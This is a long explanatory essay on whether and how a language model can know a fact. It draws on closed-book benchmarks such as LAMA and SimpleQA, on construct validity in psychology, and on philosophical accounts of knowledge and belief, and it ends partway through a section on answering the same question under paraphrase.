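# What it would mean for a language model to know a fact

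## Facts, closed-book tests and the idea of a construct

People often use large language models, which are computer programs that generate text, to look things up. If someone asks a model where Dante was born and it answers "Florence", they will usually say that the model knows where Dante was born. Researchers similarly give models sets of factual questions and report the number of right answers as a measure of knowledge. But in everyday use, knowing a fact implies more than giving one right answer. A person who knows where Dante was born can also answer when the question is worded differently, and can work out that Dante was born in Italy. Experiments can test whether models can do the same, but philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what it would show if they could not.

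### Where a model's facts come from

Inside, a language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The numbers that fix those strengths are the model's weights, or parameters, and large models have billions of them. To set the weights, developers feed in text with some of it held back. The network predicts the missing part, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the prediction better. Most current models predict the next word (strictly, the next token, which may be only a piece of a word). Such a model gives a text of $N$ words the probability

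$$p(w_1,\dots,w_N)=\prod_{t=1}^{N} p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}),$$

that is, the probability of each word given all the words before it, multiplied together. Training pushes up the probability of the texts in the developers' collection. Some older models, such as Google's BERT, learned to fill in words missing from the middle of a sentence instead. Either way, nobody enters facts one at a time. If the collected texts often give Florence as Dante's birthplace, "Florence" becomes a more probable continuation of "Dante was born in", and whatever the model retains of the fact lies in its weights.

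Developers call this first stage pre-training. It takes weeks or months and uses billions or trillions of examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Fine-tuning is later training on a smaller, specially chosen dataset. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, illustrated the difference with a sentence about Franklin D. Roosevelt. In pre-training, their model T5 received the sentence with a few words missing and learned to restore them. In fine-tuning, it received a question about when Roosevelt was born, with no accompanying text, and had to produce the year. This fine-tuning teaches the model to answer questions, but the year itself has to come from pre-training. They also warned that the training objective does not guarantee that a model learns any particular fact, and that no one can simply read off from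 the weights which facts it did learn. Researchers therefore mostly test what a model knows by asking it questions.

Many recent models write intermediate text before they answer. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) calls this text "thinking", whether a user's prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning (a "chain of thought") or the developer has trained the model to produce it unprompted. This matters for a test of knowledge because thinking gives a model more room to work an answer out from other facts or make an educated guess.

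### What counts as a fact

A fact is a true proposition, where a proposition is something a sentence can state. Much of the research uses a narrower format borrowed from databases, the triple of subject, relation and object, as in (Dante, born-in, Florence). Triples are convenient because a program can turn thousands of them into questions, but they fit some facts badly. For example, the fact that a basketball player appeared in a certain number of games for a team in one season has four parts (the player, the team, the season and the number of games).

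Calderon and colleagues keep the subject and the object but let the rest of the proposition be as complicated as it is in the source text. One of their examples is that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. Oasis is the subject and the club is the object only because Oasis comes first in the text. A direct question gives the subject and asks for the object (where did Oasis play their first gig?), and a reverse question gives the club and asks for the band. Because this order comes from the sentence rather than the event, it would be odd for a person to know the fact in one direction only.

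### Tests without books

The LAMA test (LAnguage Model Analysis) set the pattern for later tests. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) took facts from sources such as Wikidata, a public database of triples, and turned each into a sentence with a blank for the object. They defined a model as knowing a fact if it could fill the blank correctly. One item reads "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ___", and the answer is Florence. The larger version of BERT ranked Rome first and Florence second, though their log probabilities were equal to one decimal place. The main scoring rule counts only the top-ranked word, so the model failed this item.

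On the 41 Wikidata relations in LAMA, BERT's top-ranked word was right 32.3 percent of the time. For one-to-one relations, such as a country and its capital, the figure was 74.5 percent. Petroni's team wrote the sentence templates by hand and found that changing a template could raise or lower the score, so they argued that the score is a lower bound on what the model knows. This is reasonable for wrong answers, since a model may fail with a clumsy template and succeed with a better one. But right answers can mislead too, because a baseline that ignored the subject and always gave the relation's most frequent object in the test data scored 22.0 percent on the same 41 relations. Petroni's team acknowledged that BERT might have learned which names tend to occur together without "understanding" the sentences.

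Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Defining Knowledge* that a model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin, then give Hamburg when the same blank comes at the end of a longer sentence. This model knows the capital of Germany by the LAMA definition, which requires only one successful wording, though few people would say that a schoolchild who gave both answers knew it.

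LAMA's format suited models that fill blanks with single words. Roberts and colleagues used ordinary questions instead and gave the method its present name, closed-book question answering. In an open-book test, the model may search a collection of documents or receives the relevant passage along with the question. In a closed-book test, it receives only the question. Roberts and colleagues tested versions of T5 with 220 million to 11 billion parameters. Scores on questions from quiz leagues rose with model size, from 29.1 to 50.1 percent, which they took as evidence about how much knowledge the parameters held.

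Even deciding whether an answer was right took care. The three researchers checked 150 answers that the automatic scoring had marked wrong and found that 20 were right but phrased differently, and another 20 were right but missing from the answer key. Another 17 were answers to questions that nobody could have answered without more context. The other 93 were real mistakes.

Later benchmarks fixed many of these problems. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark of 4,326 short questions, each written to have a single indisputable answer that does not change over time. A typical question is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" (Michio Sugeno). A question was included only if two people independently reached the same answer. Another language model grades each response as correct, incorrect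 or not attempted, so a response of "I don't know" does not count as an error. The main score is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. Wei and colleagues wrote that SimpleQA measures factuality only for short queries with one verifiable answer, and they left open whether success on it goes with accuracy in longer writing.

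Google researchers later cut the set to 1,000 questions, partly because the original was repetitive (119 of its questions asked when various Colombian municipalities were founded). *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) describes the result in its subtitle as a benchmark "to Measure Parametric Knowledge", meaning knowledge stored in the parameters. Models take the test without search or other tools, so they can't look up the answers, but they can still work some of them out. One item asks for the age gap between the painter George Frederic Watts and his first wife, Ellen Terry, and a model that has both birth years can subtract.

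### From a right answer to an amount of knowledge

Calling such a score a measure of knowledge takes an inference with three steps:

1. The model answered this question correctly.
2. So the model knows this fact.
3. So the model's average over many such questions measures how much it knows.

Careful question-writing and grading make the opening observation reliable, but they don't support the two conclusions drawn from it. LAMA reaches the conclusion about the single fact by defining "knows" to mean only "fills this blank". A paper may define the word that way, but a reader who takes it in its usual sense will expect things that the test never examined.

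Psychologists dealt with this kind of inference long before language models existed. In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association was working out what test makers should investigate before publishing a test. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) explained the main new idea from that work in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. In their paper, a construct is an attribute that a psychologist postulates in people and expects test performance to reflect. A person may either have it or lack it, as with amnesia, or have it to some degree, as with cheerfulness. Knowing where Dante was born seems at first sight to be an attribute of the first kind. How much a model knows is a matter of degree, and neither attribute can be observed directly.

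Some tests don't need a construct. An employer who gives applicants a test with blocks may care only that the score predicts how well they will work, which the employer can check. Other tests may use a fair sample of a well-defined body of tasks that is of interest in itself. A closed-book benchmark might be defensible in this second way if someone could list all the facts and draw questions from the list at random. SimpleQA is not such a sample, because it includes only questions that at least one of four responses from OpenAI's models got wrong. Even a perfect sample would establish only how many questions of that form the model can answer.

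When neither option is available, the question becomes one of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the attribute it is said to measure. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough to support using the test to predict sweating. The claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because the test might equally measure academic ambition. Suppose the scores also correlate with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and with how badly people think under electric shock (0.55), but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Anxiety then looks like a good explanation of the scores and ambition a poor one, provided that the current theory of anxiety predicts this pattern.

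Cronbach and Meehl call the theory behind a construct a nomological network, meaning a system of laws, strict or statistical, that connect constructs with one another and with things people can observe. A construct gets its meaning from its place in the network, and at least some of the laws must involve something observable. On this view, we learn what anxiety is by learning more of the laws that involve it. It also follows that, in their words, "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

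Two consequences matter for disputes about language models. First, a failed prediction does not show where the fault lies. Suppose a model names the club where Oasis first played but cannot name the band that first played at the Boardwalk. The direct question may have been a poor test of knowledge, the theoretical network may have been wrong to tie knowing the fact to answering in both directions, or the reverse question may have been badly made, perhaps because other bands also gave their first concerts there. Second, people who hold different networks cannot validate a test for each other, which is at least as much a problem for "knowledge" as for Cronbach and Meehl's example, "aggressiveness". They imagine one psychologist who uses the word only for open attacks on others, and a colleague who includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the colleague that a test is valid may convince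 the first psychologist that it is not.

### Network first, benchmark second

Research on language models has come to these ideas late. Bean, Kearns and colleagues, who reviewed 445 articles on benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* (2025), warn that where construct validity is low a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading. The simplest statistical model of the problem, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out, is

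$$x = Lf + e,$$

where $x$ is a list of test scores, $f$ a shorter list of underlying constructs, $L$ a table of how strongly each construct affects each score, and $e$ whatever is peculiar to the individual tests. A single benchmark average is one entry in $x$. From that one number nobody can tell how much of it comes from the construct and how much from the peculiarities of the test, so there have to be several measures, together with some theory of how they should hang together.

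Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, concludes that researchers should start by writing down a theory of what a capability consists of and how it relates to other capabilities (the nomological network). They should then build tests for the component tasks and check whether scores across many models correlate where, and only where, the network predicts. If the scores don't fit, either the tests or the network must change. He would usually suspect the tests first, since benchmark design is still immature.

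He defends this against two rival accounts of validity. On the causal account, which the psychologist Denny Borsboom and co-authors put forward in 2004, a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. Freiesleben thinks this is too demanding for language models. Research into their internal workings has found mechanisms for narrow behaviours, such as adding numbers or recalling where Paris is, but nothing comparable for a broad capability like reasoning. (This objection is weaker for knowledge of single facts, since the Paris mechanism is an example of such knowledge.) The inferential account of Samuel Messick and Michael Kane requires only that the evidence support the use people make of a score. Freiesleben objects that this makes validity cover everything from statistics to the ethics of testing and offers little help in saying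 what the construct is. Kane himself accepted that theoretical constructs usually need an underlying network.

Borsboom replies to network theorists that correlations are never enough, whatever their size, and that few terms in psychology have a network rich enough to fix their meaning. Freiesleben answers that running hundreds of tests is far easier on one model than on one person, so the networks can be richer. On correlations, he concedes that a good fit does not prove that a real attribute lies behind the scores, and claims only that it partly justifies using the psychological term. This is a weaker result than many who publish benchmarks would like, but behavioural evidence can support little more without a further argument.

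His worked example is reasoning, for which psychologists already have a well-tested network in the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human cognitive abilities. The theory predicts, for instance, that reasoning scores should rise with working memory. He does not construct a network for factual knowledge. His network relates average scores across many models, whereas one for knowing a fact would have to relate a single model's answers to different questions about that fact. The obvious place to look for those relations is in philosophers' accounts of what knowing requires.

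## What philosophers require for knowing that something is so

Knowing that Dante was born in Florence is different from knowing Florence, which takes some acquaintance with the city. Philosophers who write about knowledge mostly mean the first kind, knowing that something is so. For much of the twentieth century they tried to analyse it by listing conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) reports that no such list has won wide acceptance. But an account that fails as a definition may still correctly describe how knowers usually behave, which is the part that is useful for designing a test.

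### Justified true belief and lucky answers

The list that most discussions start from has three conditions. A person S knows that P if and only if:

1. P is true;
2. S believes that P;
3. S has justification for believing that P.

Belief in this sense means having settled the question, which is more than thinking P likely. Justification means having adequate support for the belief, even if S has never defended it to anyone. Most people know that five plus five is ten but would struggle to say why, so knowing an answer does not imply being able to explain it. A knower should, however, give the same answer when the question is reworded. Someone who has settled that Dante was born in Florence should not say Ravenna when a friend asks in different words.

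The justification condition is meant to exclude lucky guesses. In 1963 Edmund Gettier showed in a three-page paper that it does not exclude all luck. In one of his cases, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. Smith has no idea where another friend, Brown, is, but he picks Barcelona at random and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. In fact Jones does not own a Ford and is driving a rented car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true and justified, yet he does not seem to know it. Bertrand Russell had already described a simpler case, in which someone reads the right time off a stopped clock.

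Language models can be right in much the same way. One LAMA question, for example, is where Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born. A model that had retained nothing about Conti might still answer Florence, because his name is Italian and Florence often appears as a birthplace. The inference would be sensible and the answer correct, but the model would have given the same answer if Conti had come from Naples. That answer alone would not show how the model reached it. Questions about people with similar names and other birthplaces would help, and so would deleting part of the question. Fierro and colleagues describe a study by Eden Biran and co-authors that used the second method, discarding facts that a model could still predict without critical parts of the prompt.

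Many philosophers tried to repair the list by adding a fourth condition. Linda Zagzebski argued in 1994 that no such repair would work as long as the added condition was independent of truth. Her method is to take a justified false belief that meets the new condition, then change the story so that the belief is true by luck. If she is right, extra checks on a model's answer can make luck less likely but will probably never rule it out.

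### Reliability and truth-tracking

Others concluded that justification was the wrong thing to add. In its simplest form, Alvin Goldman's reliabilism instead requires that the belief come from a reliable process, one that yields mostly true beliefs. Fred Dretske favoured this approach because he wanted to allow that a frog or a dog might know things. He asked those who insist on justification, "Who needs it, and why?" (quoted in an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*).

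Reliabilism suits language models for the same reason. Under reliabilism, a model that knows one fact will also be right about most other questions it answers by the same process. A good average on a benchmark is then some evidence about the individual answers, which it would not be under most other accounts of knowledge.

Whether a belief came from a reliable process depends on how we describe the process, and epistemologists call the difficulty of choosing the right description the generality problem. Suppose a model is right about nearly all capital cities and wrong about most minor painters' birthplaces. When it gets a painter's birthplace right, the process was reliable if we describe it as answering questions about places, but unreliable if we describe it as answering questions about minor painters. A reliable process can also produce a true belief by luck. In a well-known example,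 Henry drives through a county full of fake barn fronts and happens to look at the only real barn. His eyesight is reliable and he correctly believes he is looking at a barn, but it seems wrong to say he knows it.

Robert Nozick (1981) proposed that a knower's belief tracks the truth. On his account, S knows that P if P is true, S believes it, and two further conditions hold:

- If P were false, S would not believe that P. (This is called sensitivity.)
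- If P were true, S would believe that P. (This is often called adherence.)

Sensitivity separates a model that learned Dante's birthplace from books from one that answers Florence for every medieval Italian poet. If Dante had been born in Siena, the books would presumably have said so, and the first model would now answer Siena, while the second would still answer Florence. Adherence is about situations in which P stays true while other things change a little, such as the wording of the question or an irrelevant sentence in front of it. Of the classic conditions, adherence comes closest to requiring that a model give the same answer to a paraphrase.

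Most epistemologists now reject sensitivity as a requirement for knowledge, largely because of an argument that Keith DeRose published in 1995. Suppose George knows that he has hands. He also believes that he isn't a handless victim of a demon who deceives him into thinking he has hands. He would still believe this if it were false, so his belief is insensitive, and on Nozick's account he doesn't know it. George would then know that he has hands but not that he isn't a handless victim of deception, which is very odd.

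Ernest Sosa's alternative, safety, avoids this result. A belief is safe if P is true in every nearby situation in which S believes it, with "nearby" meaning roughly that the situation could easily have come about. Taken literally, safety is too easy to satisfy with settled facts. Nothing that could easily happen today would change where Dante was born, so a belief that he was born in Florence is safe even if it began as a guess. The natural repair is to ask whether the same way of answering could easily have produced a false answer. A model fails this test if it gives Berlin as Germany's capital in one sentence and Hamburg in a slightly longer one. It is unclear how different a prompt can be and still count as nearby, so a test designer has to decide.

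### Knowledge as basic, and as a guide to action

In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson argues that the search for a list of conditions was a mistake. He thinks knowledge is more basic than belief or justification, so we should use it to explain them. He still accepts that knowing has necessary conditions, including truth and safety. He also holds that a person's total evidence consists of exactly the propositions the person knows. This suggests that a knower can use what they know as a premise in working out other things.

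Williamson's account is hard to turn into a scoring rule, however. He wrote in reply to Goldman that one may have to decide whether a belief is knowledge before one can decide whether it is safe. A researcher could learn from his account what to look for, but would still have to judge separately whether the model knows.

Robert Stalnaker's 1984 definition of belief, quoted in *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025), gives a more practical criterion. Roughly, someone believes that P if they are inclined to act in ways that would satisfy their desires if P and their other beliefs were true. If we extend this idea to knowledge, knowing a fact means having correct information available to guide one's actions. A tourist who knows that Dante was born in Florence will give that answer in a quiz, look for his house there and distrust a guidebook that places his birth in Rome. The criterion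 predicts success in a wide range of tasks besides answering direct questions. It also raises the possibility that information is available for one task and not for another, which is important in later work on storage and retrieval.

### Five definitions for language models

Fierro and colleagues adapted five accounts of knowledge to language models. They also asked philosophers and computer scientists to rate informal versions of these accounts from 1 (disagree completely) to 5 (agree completely). In the table, "disagreed" means a rating of 1 or 2, and "agreed" means 4 or 5.

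| Definition | A model knows that P if | Philosopher cited | Philosophers' ratings | Computer scientists' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tb-knowledge (true belief) | P is true and the model believes it in a strong sense | Crispin Sartwell | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| j-knowledge (justified) | P is true, the model believes it, and there is a rationale for it | Robert Nozick | 47% agreed, 33.9% disagreed | 57% agreed |
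| g-knowledge (*sui generis*) | the model's "knowledge bank" includes P | Timothy Williamson | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| v-knowledge (virtue) | P is true, the model believes it, and the cause of the belief aims only at truth | Linda Zagzebski | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| p-knowledge (predictive) | the model probably tb-knows both P and the relevant propositions that follow from believing it | J. L. Austin | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

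Two of the attributions are wrong or misleading. Nozick's account of knowledge drops justification and requires a belief to track the truth, so he did not define knowledge as justified true belief. Gettier's paper, which Fierro and colleagues describe as a challenge to Nozick's definition, came out eighteen years before Nozick's account. Because of this misattribution, truth-tracking is missing from the five definitions, and survey respondents could not rate it. Williamson holds that only truths can be known, but the definition under his name has no truth condition, so a model whose knowledge bank included a falsehood would count as knowing it. The definition's very poor result in the survey is therefore little evidence about his view.

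The version of justification is also unusual, because it requires that the model, or someone studying it, can provide a rationale for P. This is stricter than what most epistemologists mean, since they don't expect people to be able to defend everything they know. It is also laxer in one way, because a model could meet the requirement by writing an explanation that doesn't describe what led to its answer.

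Fierro and colleagues recruited the survey's 105 respondents through mailing lists and personal contacts. Of these, 50.4 percent considered themselves philosophers and 36.2 percent computer scientists, while most of the rest chose neither. Respondents read a story in which forensic and DNA analysis establishes that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*, then rated statements about what it is to know this. The statements based on virtue and justification did best across the two groups. P-knowledge did poorly, which surprised the researchers. They suspect that the word "useful" in their statement put people off.

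Among the philosophers surveyed, 54 percent said language models don't have knowledge now and 11 percent said they do. Computer scientists split almost evenly, with 31 percent saying no and 34 percent saying yes. The share who said models could have knowledge in theory was higher, at 24 percent of philosophers and 55 percent of computer scientists. Only 22 percent of philosophers and 7 percent of computer scientists denied that non-humans can know things.

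These figures come from about 53 philosophers and 38 computer scientists, all volunteers, so a handful of people could move any of them by several points. The gap between the groups over present models is large enough to take seriously, but part of it may arise because people who answer yes and no to "Do language models know?" have different definitions of knowledge in mind. Forty-four percent of the computer scientists and a third of the philosophers thought that knowledge should be defined differently for non-humans.

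### The platypus test

The strong sense of belief in tb-knowledge is the most demanding part of the scheme. Fierro and colleagues start with ordinary belief: a model believes a proposition $p$ if it gives $p$ high confidence compared with the alternatives (Berlin compared with Hamburg, say). If we write this as $B(p)$, the stronger state, which they call belief⁺, is

$$B^{+}(p)\iff B(p)\;\wedge\;\forall q\,[(p\Rightarrow q)\rightarrow B(q)]\;\wedge\;\neg\exists q\,[B(q)\wedge(q\Rightarrow\neg p)].$$

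In words, the model believes $p$, believes everything that $p$ implies, and believes nothing that implies that $p$ is false.

As an illustration, Fierro and colleagues questioned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. It answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur, which is consistent. It also answered that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do. They treat these last two answers as one belief, which implies that platypuses are not mammals. They conclude that Llama-3 does not tb-know that platypuses are mammals.

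The conclusion follows only if "mammals do not lay eggs" means that no mammal ever does. In ordinary English, such a sentence can allow exceptions. People who know about penguins still say that birds fly, and linguists call sentences of this kind generics. If Llama-3's answer was a generic, it is compatible with an egg-laying mammal and there is no contradiction.

Some of Llama-3's other output supports this reading. Asked to explain step by step whether platypuses are mammals, it wrote that they lay eggs "instead of giving birth to live young like most other mammals". It added that monotremes, the group that includes platypuses, are mammals that lay eggs. But when asked what a mammal is, it listed live birth among the key characteristics and left out the exceptions, which a careful zoologist would have mentioned. Asking whether *all* mammals give birth to live young might have settled the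 matter, but the published prompts do not include that question.

Even if the strict reading is correct, its result is strange. Llama-3 would fail to know something true because of one false belief, that no mammal lays eggs. By the same reasoning, it would also fail to know that platypuses lay eggs. A child might memorise a false rule from a textbook and still be able to state both of these facts about platypuses. Most teachers would say that the child knew the facts and had the rule wrong.

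Llama-3 does know that platypuses are mammals under two of Fierro and colleagues' other definitions. It j-knows this because they accept the step-by-step explanation as a justification. It also p-knows it, because the generalisation about eggs is true most of the time. They present the example as a simple illustration and say that a real test would need a large sample of implied propositions.

### Why strict closure is too demanding

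The requirement to believe everything that $p$ implies is a strict form of epistemic closure, the principle that someone who knows $p$ also knows what follows from $p$. No finite knower could meet this requirement. If Dante was born in Florence, it follows that Dante was born in Florence or Napoleon was born in Oslo. We can replace the part about Napoleon with any other sentence, so there are infinitely many consequences, and most are too long for anyone to read.

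Other consequences are short but hard to find. The digits of a 600-digit number determine its prime factors, but a person can read the digits and have no belief about the factors. In standard logic, every logical truth follows from every proposition, so if knowing a fact required believing everything that follows from it, a person who knew Dante's birthplace would have to believe every logical truth, including those nobody has proved yet.

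Fierro and colleagues were formalising an account by Sartwell that requires much less than their definition does. In the passage they quote, Sartwell says that "no belief stands in isolation" and that nobody can believe Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above two is the sum of two primes) without having some related beliefs. The formal definition requires all of them. Fierro and colleagues' own explanation of the example is also less demanding than their definition. They say that someone who believes the conjecture must believe the definition of prime numbers and can't believe that 1 + 1 = 3.

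Their p-knowledge is meant to be the weaker alternative. In the appendix they express it as a probability:

$$K(p)\rightarrow B(p)\wedge \Pr\big(B(q)\mid p\rightarrow q\big)>0.95.$$

That is, a model that knows $p$ believes $p$, and if $q$ follows from $p$, the model very probably also believes $q$. The 0.95 is only an example. A researcher could test this on a sample if $q$ is limited to relevant propositions. The definition in the main text is less workable because it requires that the model probably *tb-knows* $p$, and tb-knowledge already includes strict closure.

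Anyone testing for knowledge of a fact also has to decide which related facts a knower must know. Fierro and colleagues ask whether a model can know that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami if it does not know that he resides in Miami. A football fan could know Messi's club without knowing where he lives. His residence does not follow logically from his job, but is a likely inference that needs extra information. A test that treats such inferences as part of knowing the original fact will sometimes fail a knower for not knowing a different fact.

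Epistemologists often weaken closure in another way, by saying that someone who knows $p$, and competently deduces $q$ from it while still knowing $p$, thereby comes to know $q$. (Nozick's account conflicts even with this, since George could deduce from having hands that he is not a handless victim.) This version covers only consequences that the knower has deduced. But it makes it reasonable to expect a knower to reach easy conclusions when asked and given time to think, which is roughly what researchers test with two-hop questions.

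### Whether a model can believe anything

Nearly every account so far includes belief, and some philosophers doubt that language models have any. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, begin with an argument on the other side: models know a lot about the world, knowing implies believing, so models have beliefs. They think that this is too quick. We can learn about the world from a dictionary, and about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, but neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything. Both merely carry information. Their argument against belief in models that have only had pre-training goes roughly as follows:

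1. A false belief is defective simply because it is false, even if it does its owner some good. (This isn't so for imagining, for example.)
2. The internal states of a model that has only learned to predict text are defective only if they make its predictions worse.
3. A false state that improved the predictions would therefore not be defective.
4. So none of the model's states are beliefs, even if some of them represent the world accurately.

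Hofweber and colleagues do not apply this conclusion to every chatbot. Developers usually train chatbots further on human ratings, which may reward truthful answers, and Hofweber and colleagues think this training can make truth the standard for a model's internal states and so turn them into beliefs. A little oddly, on this view a model might retain Roosevelt's year of birth from pre-training, and later training on quite different questions could turn this information into a belief without adding anything about Roosevelt. A behavioural test could detect the difference only if the extra training also changed the model's answers.

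A cruder argument is that a model only predicts sequences of words and so cannot know anything. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, answer that a system's goal does not determine how the system achieves it. Natural selection favours reproduction, yet humans track the truth in some areas as a by-product. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call the cruder argument the "redescription fallacy". Hofweber and colleagues don't commit it, since they grant that a model may represent the world truly as a means to better predictions. The comparison with evolution is still awkward for them, because if the process that shaped a state sets its standard of correctness, it is not obvious why the standard for human beliefs should be truth and not reproductive success.

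Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions under which it makes sense to call something inside a model a belief:

- accuracy, on questions where the model should have true beliefs
- coherence
- uniformity, so that the same representation works across different subjects
- use, meaning that the representation helps determine the output

All four are matters of degree. Coherence includes both logical consistency and getting the same result from sentences with the same meaning, such as "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup".

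Herrmann and Levinstein note that Donald Davidson and David Lewis thought we can ascribe beliefs to something only if those beliefs are coherent. Davidson argued that we can understand someone as a believer only if their beliefs largely fit together, so an isolated "belief" that fit with no others would not be a belief. If he was right, a model whose answers changed with every rewording of a question would have no beliefs for a closed-book test to measure, no matter how many of its answers matched the answer key.

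This argument is about the system as a whole, which can have lapses in coherence and still have beliefs. People are not perfectly coherent either, and Herrmann and Levinstein require only enough coherence to make the idea of belief useful. One pair of conflicting answers, such as Berlin and Hamburg, is a reason to doubt that a model has a belief about Germany's capital, but a poor reason to say that it has no beliefs at all.

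Their evidence comes from probes, small separate programs that read a model's internal activity and classify sentences as true or false. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built probes that were over 80 percent accurate on a set of common facts. In earlier work, Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", and accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent. The probes evidently picked up something other than truth. This is a failure of the measurement, and the model may still have a coherent representation of truth that the probes missed.

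On Stalnaker's view, belief also requires dispositions to act, and the evidence that language models have these is weaker. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that "language agents", which combine a language model with files that record observations and plans, believe what is written in their memory files. In one simulated town, an agent whose description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party invited the other residents. This argument doesn't extend to facts in a model's weights, which are the only facts that closed-book questions test. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, find strong evidence that language models represent the world internally, but leave open whether the models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require.

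### Knowing without being sure

Knowledge may not require belief. Colin Radford (1966) described a man who takes a quiz on English history. The man, called Albert in the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, doesn't think he knows when Queen Elizabeth died, but he correctly answers 1603. He also gets many other questions right that he thought he couldn't answer. Radford held that Albert knows the date without believing it, because his right answers show that he once learned this history and never forgot it. Eric Schwitzgebel and a co-author later found evidence that many ordinary speakers react to such cases as Radford did.

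Philosophers who think that knowing requires believing can reply that Albert does tacitly believe the date, although he does not think his belief amounts to knowledge. Alternatively, they can reply that he is too unsure of the date to know it.

A language model could easily be in Albert's position. Suppose it responds "I don't know" to a hundred SimpleQA questions, then gets seventy of them right when a researcher insists on an answer. Guessing could hardly explain that, since the questions aren't multiple choice. The model would not know these facts under Fierro and colleagues' definitions unless it assigned high confidence to its answers, but it probably would under Radford's. The right answers are good evidence that the model retained something from training, but whether to call this knowledge depends partly on why we are asking. A teacher checking what Albert learned at school will say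 that he knew the date, while an editor about to print the date would want someone who was sure of it.

Some philosophers accept a "lightweight" sense of "know" that suits the teacher. John Hawthorne points out that if someone asks how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria, the right answer seems to be the number who say "Vienna", whether or not their beliefs are justified. In this sense, a closed-book score is close to a count of known facts. But most epistemologists who accept the lightweight sense think there is also a stronger one, and their theories are about the stronger one.

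### Knowledge as an ability

Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, take another approach and credit language models with "instrumental knowledge", which they define by what a system is able to do. They contrast it with the "worldly" knowledge that people have. Their case has about four steps:

1. Language models produce appropriate outputs in many tasks.
2. This is evidence that the models have inferred the structure of those tasks.
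3. The structure of a task may reflect, in abstract form, the causes and objects in the world that lie behind it.
4. So the models have instrumental knowledge, and may have some worldly knowledge too.

To infer instrumental knowledge from a model's outputs, we need evidence that it succeeds reliably, because a single success does not establish an ability. Someone who holes one long putt may have been lucky, so we would want to see more putts, from other parts of the green, before saying that the person can putt. Likewise, one correct answer about Dante's birthplace is weak evidence that a model is able to supply it. Inferring worldly knowledge is more speculative, since a model might handle a task well by using regularities in text that have little to do with causes.

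Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don't know anything*, reject the project partly because it treats language models as agents when they are only models. Forecasters don't say that a weather model knows it will rain, even if it has predicted rain correctly every day for a month. Budding (2025) takes a position in between in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, arguing that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it, which depends on the causal structure behind a system's behaviour.

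The dispute about agency may not matter much to someone who only wants to look something up. Edward Craig argued in 1990 that people have a concept of knowledge because they need to pick out reliable informants. A person who asks a model where Dante was born has the same need, and can't be expected to guess which wording of the question will get the right answer.

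## The observable relations that knowing a fact implies

Philosophers disagree about what it would take for a model to know that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, but most of their accounts lead us to expect more than a correct answer to one question. The model should also name the Boardwalk when we reword the question, name Oasis when we ask about the club, use the fact to work out other things, and keep its answer when we change an irrelevant part of the prompt.

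Some of these expectations are part of what "know" means, so a genuine failure would show that the model doesn't know the fact. Others only describe what knowers can usually do. A rough test is to finish the sentence "She knows where Oasis played their first gig, but". The sentence contradicts itself if it ends "she thinks it was somewhere else", but not if it ends "she can't spell the name of the club".

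### Four relations

"Where did Oasis play their first gig?" and "Which venue hosted the first Oasis concert?" are about the same event and have the same answer. What a person knows is a proposition, which many sentences can express, so the knowledge shouldn't depend on the sentence. The belief condition and Nozick's adherence condition both support this relation. To say that she knows where Oasis first played, but names a different club if you ask about their first "concert", is very nearly a contradiction. Giving the same answer under paraphrase therefore belongs to the meaning of "know", as long as the knower understands both wordings. (Someone who has never come across the word "gig" might fail the original question and still know the fact.)

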